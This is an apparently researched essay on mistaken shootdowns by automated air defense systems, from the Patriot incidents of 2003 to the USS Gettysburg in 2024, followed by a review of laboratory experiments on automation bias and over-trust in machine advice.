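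Hawley says no missile existed. Electromagnetic interference had created a false track on the radar. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that uses its own seeker to find the target as it gets close. It found no ballistic missile where the computer had sent it, but it found White's jet nearby.

Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs. In that version, one battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command center, which labeled the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and decided that it and the unit it was defending were under attack. The command center then ordered two missiles launched.

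The two accounts may agree about the order, because if returning the launchers to ready status fired them, an investigator could reasonably call that an order to launch. But they contradict each other about what the radars were tracking. In Hawley's version, the trained operators were not looking at the jet, which explains how they could confuse it with a much faster missile. Central Command's summary did not explain this. However, two batteries are more likely to report the same object if a real aircraft is there.

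Patriot systems seem to have made two kinds of error in the 2003 war. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, wrote in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that some of the "missiles" on the crew's screens did not exist and others were friendly American aircraft. The Defense Science Board cautions that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents, and the public evidence does not establish them in this case.

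According to Central Command, the second battery's report made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The report was weak evidence and should have persuaded them less, because two Patriot radars with the same classification software can make the same mistake about the same aircraft.

An Army board recommended that the tactical director receive a formal reprimand from a general officer because it believed the director had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile in flight. Hawley objects that this was hindsight bias, since the board judged the decision by what people learned only later. In his view, the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do, and their commanders had encouraged them to believe Patriot was more reliable than it was.

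Hawley's objection is persuasive about the final seconds, when the director had little reason to suspect a label that everyone else accepted. It is weaker as a general defense, because the officer supervising the batteries could be expected to know which mode they were in. But the board wanted a reprimand for a different failure, and better procedures would not have let so much depend on one person's memory. Central Command ultimately decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the command's inquiry found soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but that the published summary did not explain how.

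### How often was Patriot wrong?

Published counts of Patriot's engagements differ mostly because people classify the F-16 incident differently. Patriot crews fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board rates eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, crews did not fire at another six missiles because of where they were going to land.

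| Source | Count | How it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board | 9 missile engagements, 3 fratricide incidents | Includes the F-16, because an American fired on an American battery |
| Hawley | 2 fratricides in 11 engagements | 9 missiles plus the Tornado and the F/A-18 |
| *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* | 3 friendly targets in 12 uses | Apparently adds the F-16, although Patriot never fired at it |

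Hawley calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", which is slightly wrong because the crew engaged the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) gives the same total without this error and specifies that it covers only American units.

About 18 percent of the targets that American crews fired at were friendly, based on the count of 11. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one flight in 20,000. That rate describes the risk to a pilot on one flight. The 18 percent figure is closer to what an operator needed to know when a hostile label appeared, but it probably understates how often the labels were wrong because it leaves out false tracks that nobody fired at.

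The Defense Science Board attributes the gap to the ratio of friendly to enemy objects, which was more than 4,000 to one. With about 60 batteries monitoring that traffic, radars had millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

The total also doesn't distinguish between ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. All nine successes were against ballistic missiles. By these counts, the Tornado was the only target that American crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile, and that classification was wrong. A single case cannot establish an error rate, but Patriot's good record against ballistic missiles gave the crew no reason to trust it when it classified a target as an anti-radiation missile.

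### What the inquiries blamed

The inquiries agree most about IFF. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. An Army lessons-learned briefing described by Government Executive also reported earlier failures, including tests in which so many systems queried aircraft at once that the aircraft's transponders jammed. The British board's finding was narrower because it was examining one broken transponder and one battery without the right codes.

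A working Mode 4 would have saved the Tornado, but it might not have saved White. A clear reply could have exposed the mistake if the object on the track was his jet. If Hawley is right that the track was interference, the batteries were not tracking his jet and might never have linked its reply to the track they fired on.

The British board wanted tighter classification criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. This would reduce false alarms, at the risk of missing a real missile with an unexpected flight path. The Defense Science Board criticized the system more broadly, saying that its software, displays and procedures suited a heavy missile attack rather than a war with a few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. It recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees that the automatic mode did not suit the conditions, and he attributes this to the decision to adopt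 Safeguard's logic without considering how differently Patriot would be used.

All of these reviews criticize the crews' training. According to the British board, the Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them too little practice in spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software. Hawley and colleagues report that the Army's own boards of inquiry said training practices "emphasize rote drills rather than high-level judgment". The Army briefing said that after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

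These bodies had different interests to protect, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence. The crews showed automation bias, but largely because their instructors had told them to trust the system. A soldier who stopped to question the computer would have been departing from the training.

Hawley places more of the blame on command climate, the attitudes that senior officers encourage. He says the Army wanted crews to trust Patriot without question, and that it reduced their training and experience after 1991. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone to stay vigilant that long.

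### The warning and the "dangerous middle ground"

In 1992, while working on a project for the Army's air defense community, Hawley warned the Army against relying on automatic mode and summarized the research in an unpublished paper. He says he "got nowhere". After the shootdowns, he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. One of the inquiry's technical specialists then told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

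That is Hawley's recollection, and the paper's 2005 version cannot confirm what he wrote in 1992 because it discusses the shootdowns. A better check is Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, which covers work from 1992 and 1993. It names Patriot as a system that had turned operators into supervisors. It warns that supervisors lose track of the situation and their skills decay, and that badly designed automation can lead to "catastrophic system failure".

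The warning was real, and the Army's later finding about lost skills fits it well, but the warning was general. Hawley expected operators to react too slowly when something abnormal happened, whereas in 2003 they reacted quickly but did not recognize that anything was abnormal. Hawley claims only that specialists like him can predict what kinds of error will occur, not when or how many.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley describes the underlying problem as a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control, which keeps operators constantly involved and aware of what is going on, and fully reliable automation, which would never require them to intervene. Patriot operators had to step in at critical moments but had too little to do the rest of the time to stay ready. Hawley concludes that some accidents of this kind will always be possible.

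He does not want to abandon automation. A large missile attack could overwhelm operators who approved every shot themselves, and he warns that people can also trust a system too little. Patriot's record in Iraq supports his view, since none of the missiles it engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Manual control would have made accidents like these less likely but might have let some of those missiles through.

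The Defense Science Board's call for more operator control is therefore incomplete. On April 2, a person already had to act before a launcher could fire, and did. The tactical director needed to know which mode the batteries were in and to have some reason to doubt the track. Hawley would provide that knowledge through longer training on difficult cases, so that crews learn from experience when to trust the system.

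During the war, after White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Hawley thinks waiting for approval would often have taken too long to stop a ballistic missile. No more missiles came that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction was never tested in that situation.

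## Do these shootdowns share a cause?

Excessive trust in machines cannot fully explain both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns, because the Patriot crews believed equipment that was wrong, while the Vincennes crew misread equipment that was mostly right. Later shootdowns could help identify a common cause, but the public evidence about them is uneven. Iran investigated its own forces after they destroyed Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. The US Navy released a heavily redacted report on a jet that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down in 2024. Neither Kuwait nor the United States has fully explained the loss of three American jets over Kuwait in March 2026.

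### Flight 752

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian missile unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner about five minutes after takeoff from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defenses were on high alert for retaliation, according to the German broadcaster DW.

The unit was using a Tor-M1, a mobile missile launcher with its own radar. Binnie (2020), citing the Iranian findings, reported that the crew had not realigned the system after a recent move, so it was off by 107 degrees. An error like this rotates the whole radar picture. World of Aviation gives the airliner's true heading as 309 degrees, roughly northwest. Adding 107 degrees gives a heading of 56 degrees, so an airliner on its assigned route out of Tehran looked like an aircraft approaching from the southwest. Binnie describes the 56 degrees as the airliner's bearing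 from the launcher, not its heading. On either reading, the radar detected a real aircraft and displayed it wrongly.

The operator decided that the aircraft was a threat. He tried to report it to the military coordination center but got no response. Under Iranian procedure, operators who cannot reach the center and receive no fire command "are not authorised to fire", according to the investigators, as quoted by OPSGROUP, an association for people who run international flights. The operator fired anyway, then fired again about 30 seconds later.

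The coordination center had cleared the flight to depart, according to AINonline's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). The military therefore knew about the airliner, but the missile operator apparently did not. Iran's investigators described a chain of four errors, in alignment, communications, identification and the decision to fire without an order. According to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020), they stressed that the operator could have broken it.

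Canada, which lost many citizens on the flight, appointed its own experts to review the evidence. Their report, *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, called Iran's explanation incomplete. The Forensic Team found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator mistook the airliner for a hostile target and fired without approval, and no evidence that anyone ordered the attack. But Iran had not revealed what, if anything, he did to check whether the aircraft was civilian. Iran had also examined only the operator's conduct, although his immediate commanders should have noticed such a large misalignment. The team thought that an overloaded command network might explain the unanswered call.

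Iran was investigating its own armed forces and placed most of the blame on one operator, so its account of his superiors deserves less confidence than its account of the radar. *Command and Control Failures* points out that Iran also did not explain why the center's civilian radar and flight data failed to reach the unit. The public evidence does not show whether the Tor-M1 itself labeled the airliner hostile or only displayed a track that the operator interpreted. The rule to wait for an order would have saved the airliner had the operator followed it, but the launcher could fire without one.

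### The Gettysburg

Early on December 22, 2024, the Gettysburg fired at two Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and the other passed about 100 feet from the second jet. The Gettysburg was an Aegis ship like the Vincennes, but it had one of the most modern versions of the system and far better networked sensors, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*.

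Aegis had failed to mark the jets as friendly, and the ship's screens showed them as "unknown" rather than hostile. The IFF system had repeatedly shown old replies or failed to match its data with other sensors, according to the Navy investigation quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also worked badly for weeks and went down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing.

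The crew believed the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels whom the Truman's aircraft had just attacked. This fear was reasonable because the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023 and had launched drones and cruise missiles at the strike group that night. The Gettysburg's operators also thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

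The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over on the Gettysburg and nobody had told it that the IFF system was faulty. The fault made a missing reply weaker evidence of a missile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working system gets replies from 95 percent of friendly aircraft. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friend. If the system is broken and gets no replies at all, silence is equally likely from both and is not evidence for either. The Tornado had the same problem in 2003, but the likely fault was aboard the aircraft and the Patriot crew could not have known about it, whereas people on the Gettysburg knew their ship's system was faulty.

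Navy procedure was for sailors to give "forceful backup", meaning to speak up firmly when a colleague seemed to be making a mistake. Investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not give that backup, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

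At the strike group's headquarters, a military lawyer was the first to notice something wrong, after seeing friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigators also thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot, which is a demanding standard because the two launches came only about a minute apart.

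U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames poor joint training, backup and cohesion, and does not mention the faulty equipment. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that no mechanical failure contributed, but also lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown. The investigation is a better guide, and it counted the condition of the IFF and Link 16 systems among the circumstances that made the decision wrong.

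Investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). That is close to the definition of automation bias, but this crew's error differed from the Patriot crews' because they had no computer warning of an incoming missile. They missed the jets' identity because the system did not flag it, which is closer to an error of omission. They then decided for themselves that the aircraft were hostile, as the Vincennes's crew had done.

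### Kuwait, March 2026

On March 2, 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the US war against Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot them down by mistake while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking.

*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, although "air defenses" suggests missile batteries on the ground. According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), an American official told the Wall Street Journal that a single F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles, and another said this happened soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti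 airspace. The defense publisher Janes described the single-pilot account as uncorroborated.

Six months later the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire, but public information still did not fully explain the misidentification (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*). Valduga also reports that specialists who examined images of the incident concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets.

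It is therefore well established that Kuwaiti forces shot down the jets, and fairly likely that a fighter did so. No public evidence shows what the pilot's instruments displayed, what the pilot thought the jets were, or what the rules allowed. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* finds it highly improbable that one pilot would make the same mistake three times at close range, and cites a fighter pilot who wonders whether the attack was deliberate. Until investigators publish more, this case cannot support any theory about automation.

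A newer case is just as unclear. An American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026, after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026).

### A mistake made by eye

In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The pilots had radar and IFF equipment, but they made the decisive identification by eye. They flew close enough to look at the helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi ones.

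Mistaken shootdowns therefore do not require much automation, and a list of automated accidents cannot show whether automation makes them more common. To learn that, researchers would need to compare how often crews with and without automation fire on the wrong aircraft in similar conditions. Investigations of individual shootdowns do not provide that comparison.

### Three explanations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some technologies make accidents unavoidable, or "normal". These technologies are complex, so small faults combine in ways that nobody foresees. They are also tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. Their speed requires central control, but their complexity requires people on the spot who understand the problem and can improvise, and an organization cannot fully provide both.

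Scholars of high-reliability organizations are more optimistic. They studied groups that operate dangerous technology with few accidents, including the crews of the US Navy's nuclear-powered carriers and submarines. They credit these groups' safety records to habits such as deferring to expertise, learning from failures, and moving authority between the center and the front line as the situation requires. If they are right, better organizations could prevent many of the accidents that Perrow considers inevitable.

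The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing*, thinks both schools start their analysis too late, after the military has put a system into service. American military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and its users try it near the end. By then, major changes are slow and expensive. Crews may end up with displays that are hard to read under stress. Designers may overlook hazards because they do not know how soldiers will use the system, and may leave known hazards in place because fixing them would mean starting again.

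His example of a design that did not match its use is a Patriot failure near the end of the 1991 Gulf War. An Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. A timing error had kept the local Patriot battery from intercepting it.

Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. Binary arithmetic cannot represent one tenth exactly, just as decimals cannot represent one third exactly, so the stored value was too small by about 0.0000001 seconds. The error was harmless for an hour or two, but after 100 hours the computer had counted 3.6 million tenths and the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 meters in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place.

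Technical specialists already knew about the problem and had written a fix. According to Ding, they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. He blames the gap between the Army's users and the contractor, Raytheon. He argues that the accident was not "normal" in Perrow's sense, because people understood the cause and had a remedy. He also argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented it.

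That last claim is too strong. Restarting the computer regularly would have kept the error small, even with the old software. The Army might have saved those soldiers if it had been better at sharing technical warnings with its crews.

### How well do the explanations fit?

The Gettysburg shootdown involved a familiar, preventable failure. Nobody had told the new shift about the IFF fault, although the IFF and Link 16 problems were weeks old. The case looks at first like a normal accident because the shift change, a helicopter landing that limited the ship's radar, the IFF malfunction, and a fault in the radar plane overhead all came within a short period.

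Perrow's theory fits the 2003 loss of the Navy F/A-18 better. Ding writes that when nearby Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley's account of a false track and Central Command's account of a real jet could both be right if the radars produced the false track by following the jet. It would have been hard to foresee such a track appearing under a new procedure in which readying a launcher also fired it.

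Institutions have a reason to prefer describing an accident as unpredictable, since that makes it hard to blame anyone. According to the Forensic Team, Iran attributed the loss of Flight 752 to an unanticipated chain of events. But a crew should obviously check a radar's alignment after moving it.

The high-reliability scholars can explain much of what went wrong on the Gettysburg. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group, and a planned ten-day group exercise had shrunk to two. The ship commanded the group's air defenses, but its crew took no part in planning that night's strikes and did not understand when the aircraft would return. But the strike group was built around a nuclear-powered carrier, a kind of ship these scholars treat as a model. Ding notes that many of the operations they studied were not combat, so safety did not have to compete with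 the need to shoot first.

Flight 752 is harder for them to explain. They think it is a strength when experienced operators can depart from procedure, but following procedure here would have saved everyone on board. They could reply that this operator had no special knowledge to act on, and that a reliable organization would have answered his call. That is fair, but it makes their theory hard to test, because almost any organization looks unreliable after it has shot down an airliner.

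Ding's best evidence comes from the Vincennes. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with an earlier system, argued that the Aegis display should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He recalls "literally screaming at my boss" about it. He says the Navy reviewed the written requirements in one meeting that lasted a few hours.

Jaffe told this story after the shootdown, which had proved him right, so hindsight may have influenced his account. But before the accident, the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, had interviewed people about Aegis testing. It found that the tests were unrealistic and that crews could work out roughly when and from where a simulated attack would come. The designers and testers had therefore learned little about how crews would cope with a surprise.

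Official inquiries can easily miss this kind of cause. Ding counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the 153-page Fogarty report and none to RCA. He argues that military officers usually conduct such inquiries and prefer not to implicate the senior officials who buy the equipment.

Patriot also fits Ding's argument. Testers found before 2003 that it could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. A Navy officer told reporters that the Gettysburg's IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". Ding's theory would require that the Navy had left sailors out of the design, but whether it did is not publicly known. No other American ship with this problem is publicly known to have shot down a friendly jet, so something about the Gettysburg's crew or situation must also have mattered.

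The same is true of the Vincennes, since operators on the Sides judged the aircraft correctly that morning, although they were not in a gun battle. Ding argues that even a very good crew might have struggled with the Aegis displays. He also mentions a *Newsweek* report that the officer directing the Vincennes's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen. Better training might have helped him regardless of how RCA had designed the system.

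Ding's theory explains less about cases where software design was not the main problem. It does not explain the Black Hawk shootdown, and nothing published about Flight 752 shows that users' absence from the design process contributed. His accident cases are all American, and his only example of success is an Air Force tool that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its programmers fixed an overload within 12 hours with help from users, but unlike an air defense system, the tool did not have to identify targets. Ding himself doubts that continuous updating would suit nuclear command and control.

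Ding's theory and the high-reliability school are compatible. Poor design can make many crews prone to the same mistake, while training and communication affect which crew makes it. Perrow's theory adds less here because people already knew about most of the important faults. These cases cannot rule out his broader claim that some accidents are unavoidable.

Four of the shootdowns do share a more specific pattern, in which the people who fired expected an attack while others in their own forces had information that could have corrected them. Operators on the Sides had recognized the airliner in 1988. A Patriot headquarters with a view of the wider airspace could have questioned the label on the Tornado. Iran's coordination center had cleared Flight 752, and people aboard the Gettysburg knew that its IFF system was unreliable. In each case, the information either never reached the person deciding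 whether to fire or arrived too late.

This pattern among accidents does not prove a cause. Crews who expected an attack and lacked information must often have held their fire or fired correctly, but investigators rarely write reports about those occasions.

### The incidents by type of error

The classifications below describe what people did with the information they had. They do not by themselves show automation bias. At Dhahran, for example, the crew probably had no practical way to notice the error.

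| Incident | What the equipment reported | What people believed | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code; also a military code from another aircraft | A diving F-14 | Misread correct altitude data; attached a genuine IFF reply to the wrong aircraft |
| Dhahran, 1991 | No usable track of the incoming Scud | The battery was working | Omission |
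| Black Hawks, 1994 | Little that decided the outcome | Iraqi helicopters | Visual misidentification |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The same | Commission |
| F-16, 2003 | A hostile target | Nobody was at the controls to judge | Unsupervised automation; no Patriot launch |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | The same | Commission, combined with confusion about the operating mode |
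| Flight 752, 2020 | A real aircraft in the wrong direction | A hostile aircraft | Commission, if relying on a false direction counts as following advice; also a breach of procedure |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unknown aircraft | Cruise missiles | Closest to omission: the crew missed friendly jets that the system had not marked |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Cannot yet be classified |

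## What do experiments show about people who take advice from machines?

In laboratory experiments, researchers give one group of people an automated aid and compare their decisions with those of a group without it, presenting both with the same events. The shootdown inquiries had no such comparison, so they cannot show what the same crews would have done without their machines. The researchers also decide when the aid will fail, so they know how much trust it deserves. But their tasks are simpler, they cannot reproduce the danger, and many of their volunteers have been students.

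### A simulated cockpit, with and without an aid

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of this kind. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, gives the details.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone, which happened 100 times in all.

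Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid worked on 88 events, gave no prompt on six, and gave a wrong instruction on six. The other students had only the gauges and the map.

| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average without it |
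|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid gave no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid made errors of omission, missing 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following its wrong instructions 65 percent of the time even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

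Even so, the aid improved the overall score. By these figures, it increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it worked and reduced them by about 0.52 per event when it failed. Assuming people would have used a worse aid the same way, it would have stopped helping if it had failed on about one event in five. This calculation counts all errors equally. In air defense, one wrong shot can do more harm than many correct identifications prevent, so an aid could raise the average score while making the worst outcome more likely.

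On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. Although they underestimated its reliability, they still followed it when it was wrong. Asking operators whether they trust a machine is therefore a poor substitute for watching whether they check it.

Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), while those who felt they could leave responsibility for the tasks to the aid tended to follow more (0.66).

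Checking the aid's advice was unusually easy in this experiment because an infallible gauge was on the same screen. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no such gauge. The students' many errors are worrying because a glance would have prevented them. But the students were also much more clearly wrong to rely on the aid than a crew with no better source would be.

### Professional pilots

Professional pilots, who might take the task more seriously than students, made similar errors on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, according to Aviation Today. Researchers reminded them beforehand that an engine fire has five indicators besides the computer's alert. During the flight, the computer gave a false fire alert, and nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterward, the same pilots wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that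 shutting down the engine without other signs would be less safe.

These pilots knew the right rule but did not follow it. That experiment had no group without the alert. In a study by other researchers, 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of crews with paper checklists.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether accountability would make pilots more careful. Telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable, regardless of what they had been told, were more likely to check the automation against other evidence and made fewer errors.

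The researchers found the link between feeling responsible and checking more only when they went back over the data, and it may just mean that careful people do both. It does not show that an organization can make people feel responsible. The reprimand that an Army board wanted for Patriot's tactical director would have been accountability imposed from outside, which did not help in this experiment.

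The pilots also tended to remember seeing evidence that they had expected but that had not been there. This makes it more plausible that the coordinator on the Vincennes perceived a dive because he expected one, as the Navy specialists thought.

### Why people fail to check

Skitka suggested several explanations to Aviation Today. People like to save effort, and accepting the computer's answer is easier than monitoring the instruments. People also work less hard in a group than alone, and they may treat the computer as a teammate who shares the responsibility. Or they may defer to it as an authority because it seems smarter than they are.

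It is less clear whether people ignore the other instruments or look at them and believe the computer anyway. This matters because a reminder to check the instruments can help only people who are ignoring them. To find out, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario about a twin-engine plane. The computer reported that one engine was on fire, but the gauges indicated that the other engine was failing. The students made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, and each time they learned how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

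Most students followed whichever source was more reliable, and they showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator came from failing to check, because students who saw both readings did not favor the computer.

That conclusion is too broad. People in the scenario had exact reliability figures and no other tasks, but nobody could have given a Patriot crew such figures for the track on its screen. Later laboratory studies found that some people see the contradictory reading and discount it, while others look directly at it without taking it in.

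People are less likely to check a machine's work when their workload is heavy. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The aid did not lighten the workload for Skitka's students, who found the work just as hard with it as without it and steered no better.

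An aid's good record can also make people less careful. In a 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. This is probably because checking a reliable aid almost always seems like a waste of effort, so people check less and get little practice at recognizing failures. When accuracy varies, they probably see enough failures to keep checking.

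Kahn and colleagues infer from this that more accurate algorithms make automation bias more likely. The finding does not fully support that inference, because it concerns steady versus varying accuracy rather than high versus low accuracy. A more accurate aid may still cause less harm overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor aid is wrong 100 times in 1,000 and its users catch 80 of those mistakes, while an excellent aid is wrong once in 1,000 and its users never catch it. The poor aid leads to 20 bad decisions and the excellent aid to one, though its users are unprepared for that error.

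People may also carry trust from one machine to another. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn et al.) cites a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated driving system then extended their trust to other systems, which might be less capable. Patriot crews may have done something similar within one system, if its reputation against ballistic missiles led them to trust it when it labeled a target as an anti-radiation missile.

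### Reminders, partners and explanations

In another experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students who did the same simulated flying. Some worked alone and others in pairs, half saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, and their training varied. Only the training clearly affected how often they followed wrong instructions.

| What the training said | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
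|---|---|
| You can check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| People over-rely on such aids, in these two ways, so check | 2.59 |

Teaching students about automation bias reduced their errors of commission by about a third, but they still followed more than 40 percent of the aid's wrong instructions. Neither ordering them to check nor the "Verify" label reliably helped. Nothing in the experiment reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The label could not prompt anyone when the aid missed an event, because it appeared only with an instruction.

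Pairs did no better than students working alone. This is discouraging for procedures that rely on a second officer to catch mistakes, but the test was weak. The second student had up to 75 multiplication problems to do while monitoring, could not press the buttons, and watched the same screen as the first. A partner with a separate source of information and time to study it might help more. Operators on the Sides, who watched Flight 655 on their own ship's equipment, judged it correctly.

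Drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs make people think critically about an AI system's output and verify it independently. Explanations, which many designers hope will make AI systems safer, can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or demand too much mental effort, especially among people who know little about AI.

These findings are compatible with the failure of the "Verify" label, because students could read the word and press the button anyway. A stronger design would make operators record their own assessment before seeing the machine's. Two recent experiments on military target identification used this sequence to measure changes of mind, but did not test it as a safeguard.

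### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except that those in Russia and China covered only cities.

Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback. In ten more rounds, they had ten or seven seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

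After answering, participants in eight of the nine experimental conditions received advice from what the researchers called a team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers said this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. Participants could then keep or change their first answer. In the ninth condition, they got no advice and no chance to change their answer.

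The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong, so it was right only about half the time, no better than a coin toss between the two possible answers. Participants did not know this, and the description of "extensive testing" suggested that the advice was more reliable.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but not enough to know its limits. They scored people on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the lowest scores, rose to a peak of 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest.

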